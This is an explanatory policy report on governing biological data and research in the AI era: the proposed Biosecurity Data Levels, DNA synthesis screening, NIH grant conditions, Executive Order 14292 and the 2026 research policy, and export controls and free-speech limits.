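Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed "a framework" for governing certain biological data. According to the *Science* article's abstract, they endorsed an "entreaty", a short statement calling for action to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as making bioweapons. The abstract presents the BDL proposal as an expansion of the entreaty's call for data access controls, so Axios overstated the researchers' support if it meant the BDL framework. Four of the article's twelve authors, including Pannu but not Bloomfield, had joined the entreaty.

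The entreaty came out of a February 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that participants published 27 such statements, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. The one on AI suggested tiered "data access levels" but cautioned that tiers alone would not be enough. The abstract of Bromberg's *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* adds that developers have yet to build or adequately evaluate many of the possible safeguards. The signatories therefore endorsed the general idea of data controls months before the *Science* article set out its five levels.

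### Would the rules have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The most useful criticism comes from Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who likes the proposal. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), he applied the framework to the first weeks of 2020. He thinks much of the early research on how the new coronavirus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

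Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed that expert panels lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. Turner replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most. Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. At that stage, a panel might not yet have convened, and it would have had to rule on an uncertain threat.

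Some of the delays would have been shorter than this suggests. The genome would probably have been BDL-1 data, available to registered users, and vaccine developers could have applied for the rest. But many groups contributed in those weeks, and even a short approval process for each would have added up. The workshop paper's exception for a "significant and ongoing" outbreak would not have solved this, because in early January nobody knew whether the outbreak was significant.

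A better exception would start automatically, for example when a health agency reports human infections with a new virus, and the panel would decide whether to end it. That would reduce delay, but a false alarm would release sensitive data that nobody could take back. It also would not resolve the problem Turner raises, that the cases for openness and for restriction are both strongest in an outbreak.

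### Public data, open science and other countries

Much pathogen data is already public, so critics can fairly ask what the controls would achieve. Pannu argues that the most informative data is still to come, because governments and philanthropies are now paying for large, systematic experiments designed for AI. This is plausible for functional data. The argument also implies that the controls will achieve less with each year that such data goes online without them.

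The harm to science is harder to estimate. The WHO considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that experts have criticised earlier plans to restrict them. Openness also helps academics advance their careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner, who sits on promotion committees, doubted that most such committees would give a model released under managed access the credit they now give open software. He was discussing a separate proposal to control access to models, but a scientist who could not publish a model trained on BDL-4 data would have the same difficulty.

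Tiers might sometimes increase access, though. EBRC (2026), a US engineering-biology consortium, argues that managed access would make it safe to open federal biological data, which can create new risks when individually harmless records are combined. Trusted research environments could also bring scattered datasets together in a common format, which researchers already want. Laboratories that now withhold sensitive results would gain a formal way to share them.

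No single country can make the system work for long, because a dataset published abroad is available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that all nations with significant biological research would eventually need similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none gains from the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as an example of cooperation on data. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the project's partners agreed to share data, while these rules would require countries to withhold it. The United States could still achieve something by going first because, as Rozenshtein and colleagues note, most of the data in the higher levels comes from there.

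### The Genesis Mission and adoption so far

The US government is encouraging the production of more scientific data for AI. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets to speed up research. Axios contrasted the BDL proposal with this "move fast" agenda. Pannu sees the mission as a reason to settle the rules now, and she cites similar spending plans by the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. Producing more data and controlling access to it are compatible in principle. A programme that creates new datasets can build in access controls from the start far more easily than it can add them later, and only data on dangerous viruses would need strict controls.

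Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, recommending secure, tiered data sharing to help both research and security. They also say that funders have yet to invest in biosecurity on a matching scale.

As of late 2026, no government or research funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels, and the NIH has not issued the stopgap version. In March, Pannu called the levels a new concept and hoped policymakers would take them up. EBRC wrote in April that the United States still needed a framework for governing biological data, and in August Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still making recommendations on the subject.

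## Screening DNA orders and the limits of federal legal power

Rules on models and data are meant to keep people from obtaining a dangerous design. Synthesis screening applies later, when a customer asks a company to turn a design into physical DNA or RNA.

### Is controlling DNA orders enough?

Some scientists think policing this step would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the biologists David Baker and George Church for the argument that a biological model's output is only information and does no harm until somebody makes the molecule. If that is right, governments could leave models and data alone and concentrate on the companies that sell DNA. Baker and Church also warned that people could misuse protein-design tools to produce dangerous biological agents.

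Bloomfield and colleagues replied in 2024 that screening is "critical and necessary" but insufficient, and gave three reasons. No country then required it by law. The White House had recently told recipients of federal money to buy only from sellers that screen, but the requirement did not apply to the private sector. Even a universal requirement would miss some cases, because there are ways to obtain a sequence other than ordering it finished from a company.

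The first two reasons show only that the law was missing, which legislatures could fix. Only the third answers Baker and Church, because it would still hold if every country required screening. But it doesn't establish how much risk would remain, which affects how much extra regulation of models and data is worthwhile.

People who work on screening do not expect it to stop every dangerous order either. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out goals for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy genetic material cheaply and easily. The field could meet the first goal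 with almost a fifth of companies not screening. Those companies might account for very few sales, but someone with bad intentions could still buy from one of them.

In their March 2026 conversation, Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed the case for mandatory screening alongside the imbalance between offence and defence in biology. An attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas defenders have to detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people. The greater this imbalance, the more it is worth spending to stop a dangerous order at the start.

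### Screening rules in late 2026

For sixteen years, the US government has asked companies to screen DNA orders without requiring all of them to do so. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then led to a screening framework, released in April 2024. The framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. Grantees had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

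After revoking the 2023 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, in May 2025. It gave the White House science office 90 days, until August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed since the order and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

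The U.S. has since issued a new DNA screening policy that covers federal grantees but leaves out other buyers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the policy a workable system for federally funded science. NTI wants Congress to cover the other buyers and notes that the legislative text already exists.

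Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant and a start-up with only private investors want the same DNA sequence. The university has to choose a supplier that screens orders, while the start-up may buy from anyone. Someone planning harm is unlikely to apply for a federal grant first, so the funding condition directly binds the customers who are least likely to be dangerous. It may still help indirectly, because universities buy a lot of DNA, and a supplier that wants their business may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems.

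*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) makes a similar argument about other countries. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, but Hopkins thinks that US rules on who may sell to American customers could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. That is plausible for suppliers that depend on the American market, but such rules would do little about a company that sells only elsewhere.

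Hopkins also finds unusually good political conditions for a US law. Both parties treat screening as a matter of national security, and the industry supports a legal requirement. The obstacles include gridlock in Congress, limits on federal jurisdiction, and the danger that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Industry support helps a bill pass but also increases that last danger, since established suppliers may prefer standards they already meet.

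### How the NIH governs biology

In *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield explains why so much oversight of biology depends on grant conditions. Congress has told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture to regulate a small number of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Outside that list, Congress has not told any agency to regulate biological research, and the NIH took on much of the work without being asked to by Congress.

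The federal government's most obvious source of power is money. The NIH had a budget of $48 billion in 2024, and more than 80% of it goes to grants. An institution that accepts NIH money for genetic research must apply the agency's safety rules to all such research on its premises, including privately funded projects. A scientist doing the same research at a company without grants does not have to follow those rules.

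The NIH also controls data that researchers need through its dbGaP archive, which holds genetic data on about five million people. The committees that control access to nearly all of this data approved about 78% of requests in fiscal year 2023. In early 2025, the agency began asking applicants to certify that they knew of no significant potential for their research to harm US national security. Congress had not ordered this, and the sample donors had not made it a condition of their consent.

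Its third source of power is prestige, which leads others to adopt its rules voluntarily. The best example is ethical review of research on people. The NIH devised review by fellow scientists for its own hospital in 1953, and by 1966 the government had extended local review to institutions with federal health grants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) copied the model for drug trials, including company-run ones, in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law for federally funded research in 1974.

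This history suggests how DNA screening could become universal. Screening also began as voluntary guidance and became a funding condition. But ethical review reached private companies because the FDA already had power over drugs and could refuse to approve them. No agency has comparable power over everyone who buys DNA, so screening is more likely to need a new law. Congress also acted in 1974 after a series of research scandals, and legislators would presumably prefer to act before a comparable failure in biosecurity.

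### When a stricter agency should take over

Bloomfield thinks the NIH has advantages as a regulator. Its staff understand the science, researchers respect it, and it can act quickly. The day after the 1975 Asilomar conference ended, an NIH committee adopted the scientists' recommendations on genetic engineering as interim rules. Detailed guidelines followed within sixteen months. A conventional regulator might have needed a new statute and a formal rule-making process before it could act.

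The NIH's closeness to scientists is also its main weakness. The agency rarely inspects laboratories for compliance with its safety rules, and it has often used self-regulation to avoid stricter oversight. After the Asilomar conference, its director rallied scientists against bills to regulate genetic engineering, and he later described biologists as his "scientific constituents".

An agency that supports risky research is badly placed to judge it, as the NIH's handling of bird-flu research shows. In 2011 scientists found changes that let the virus spread through the air between mammals, and a federal biosecurity board recommended that journals leave out some of the methods. The NIH's director and two colleagues publicly defended the value of the research. The board reversed its advice after infectious-disease experts objected and new evidence suggested that the altered strains were less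 lethal than wild bird flu. The board may well have been right to change its mind. The dispute still led to stronger rules. In 2012 the White House told funders to look for especially risky projects, and from 2014 institutions that took federal money had to set up their own committees to assess them.

Bloomfield would not turn the NIH into an ordinary regulator, because that would damage the relationship with scientists that makes the agency effective. He would keep self-governance for choosing projects and for much routine oversight. He writes that lawmakers should bring in "a more enforcement-minded agency" when serious errors are hard to spot, when academic incentives conflict strongly with the public interest, or when mistakes could have dire consequences.

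The "or" makes this test very broad, since plenty of medical research could have dire consequences for somebody. Later in the draft, Bloomfield's outline for the reform section gives a narrower test, which requires both that scientists' interests diverge from the public's and that failure be highly consequential. The narrower test is more useful because it explains why danger alone doesn't require a new regulator. If scientists suffered most of the harm from their own mistakes, they would have good reason to police themselves.

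In his outline, Bloomfield says that biosafety and biosecurity probably meet the narrower test. This seems right for work that could start a pandemic, since the scientist gains a publication while other people bear most of the risk. It also explains why, in his science-policy papers, he favours an independent Pathogen Data Board over a permanent NIH programme. But the test doesn't settle how the stricter agency should be designed, or how it would attract experts who could find better-paid or more interesting work elsewhere.

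The argument is unfinished. In the draft Bloomfield circulated in 2025, the introduction and the first of four parts are written out, but the assessment of the NIH's record is mostly in outline. Fordham Law School does not list a completed version among his representative publications.

### Whom the new research rules bind

Bloomfield opens the draft with Executive Order 14292 because it shows how much the government can do with grants and the limits of that power. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This term generally refers to experiments that make a pathogen better at infecting or killing animals, although experts dispute the definition. Bloomfield says the order's larger aim was to govern all pathogen research in the United States, whoever pays for it.

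The order treats federally funded and unfunded research differently. According to a summary by LegisTrack, a site that follows legislation, agencies must write enforceable terms into grants and contracts, with penalties that include suspending funds and something close to a ban on future awards. For high-risk research without federal money, the order calls for a national strategy. A president can direct federal agencies and set terms for much of the money they award, but needs legal authority from Congress to punish a private laboratory that takes none of it.

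The government issued its permanent policy in July 2026. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy bars all federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and for research in or involving countries or entities of concern. Other life-science research comes under a new risk-based oversight system. Agencies had 120 days to publish instructions and 90 days to set up a single independent body to review projects. Research that NIH had already paused would stay paused until both were in place.

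The notice says that all research institutions "are expected to" comply, but its specific requirements are for institutions that receive federal life-science funding. Institutions without such funding may choose to follow the policy, as private companies once sought NIH approval for genetic experiments, but the notice does not identify any penalty for those that refuse. The NIH followed in August with a draft biosafety policy, which will not be binding until the agency makes it final.

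| Rule | Whom it binds | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Laboratories working with listed pathogens and toxins | Acts of Congress |
| NIH safety guidelines | Institutions that take NIH money for genetic research, including their privately funded projects | Grant conditions |
| 2024 DNA-screening framework | Recipients of federal life-science money, when they buy DNA or machines to make it | Grant conditions |
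| Executive Order 14292 | Federal agencies, and their grantees through new grant terms | The president's direction of agencies |
| July 2026 research policy | Federal agencies and institutions with federal life-science money | Funding bans and grant conditions |

None of the rules in the table would cover a vaccine company that takes no federal money and works on a virus that is not a select agent. Only the first rule applies regardless of funding, and it is limited to select agents. But some local governments have written the NIH guidelines into their own law, so the company's legal duties could depend on which city it is in.

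The independent review body partly answers Bloomfield's complaint that scientists judge their own field, but it can help only with research the government already has power over. Bloomfield also objects to how the administration has used its power. His outline says the gain-of-function ban greatly expanded earlier policy and showed little regard for expertise, with political appointees directly overruling NIH staff. Someone could agree with him that the NIH is too lenient and still think this is a poor way to replace it.

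### Export controls and private information

Export controls are another source of government power, and they do not depend on grants. In *Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation*, Bloomfield argues that these controls have long covered technical information that private people and companies create. Lawyers usually think of patents and trade secrets as protecting inventors, sometimes against the government. He argues that these rights also make inventors easier to regulate where national security is concerned.

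The federal government restricts the sharing of technical information mainly through two sets of rules, as Lisa Larrimore Ouellette explains in a Jotwell review of an earlier draft. Under the first, the State and Commerce Departments restrict transfers of thousands of kinds of proprietary technology. A transfer doesn't have to cross a border, so officials can stop an American company from sharing information with a foreign employee in its own US office. They have also claimed authority abroad, and fined an Irish company for selling disk drives to China. Under the second, the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it would threaten national security.

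Patents help the government because inventors must describe their inventions to a federal office when they apply, so officials can learn about an invention and act before the public knows of it. Trade secret law helps because a company must keep a secret to have it legally protected, which gives the company a reason to record what it knows and limit who can see it. When the government then forbids a transfer, the company already has many of the procedures it needs to comply.

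Bloomfield makes this argument about inventive information in general, and his abstract does not single out AI or biology. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, applies the rules to both. The Commerce Department's regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, including dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an AI model produces such information during a safety test, the company may need a licence to show the results to a foreign colleague. That could complicate the evaluations that Bloomfield and colleagues want, because many AI and biology teams are international. A government that required testing would need to ensure that evaluators could legally discuss their findings.

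Export controls bind far more people than grant conditions do, including companies that grant conditions don't cover, such as the vaccine company above. But they mainly govern who may receive information, so they would not generally stop the company from doing a risky experiment or sharing the results with American staff. This makes them a poor substitute for a law on laboratory safety or DNA orders.

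### Free speech and political pressure

Any power to suppress dangerous information can also be used to suppress information that people ought to have. During the two world wars, Congress allowed the government to censor many kinds of communication. According to Ouellette's review, the government dropped the broader controls during the Cold War and concentrated on industrial patents and trade secrets, partly to balance security with free speech. Enforcement eased under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama, then increased sharply under Trump and further under Biden.

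Ouellette asks whether limiting the controls to industrial information is enough to protect free speech under the First Amendment, or whether patents and trade secrets can contain speech that deserves more protection. She also expects unintended effects. Inventors may forgo patents rather than risk a secrecy order, and the public would then lose the disclosure that patents are supposed to bring. As companies use confidentiality agreements more, they may also unintentionally bring more information within the government's reach.

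Grant conditions carry a related danger, because their power over a whole institution makes them useful for biosecurity but also attractive to an administration with other aims. In August 2025 slides on the grants paper, Bloomfield described "an era of weaponized science funding". He accepts that the NIH may require the research it funds to be ethical and effective, but thinks it may not legitimately use that money to control student discipline, university investments or hiring unrelated to the research.

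This strengthens the case for passing a statute rather than adding more grant conditions. Congress could define which research or DNA orders a rule covers, apply it to everyone regardless of funding, and let people challenge decisions in court. The free-speech problem would remain, particularly for the pathogen-data proposal. That proposal would restrict results that university scientists normally publish, so its defenders could not rely on the Cold War compromise of limiting controls to industrial secrets. They would have to persuade courts that the danger from a narrow class of data justifies restricting scientific publication.
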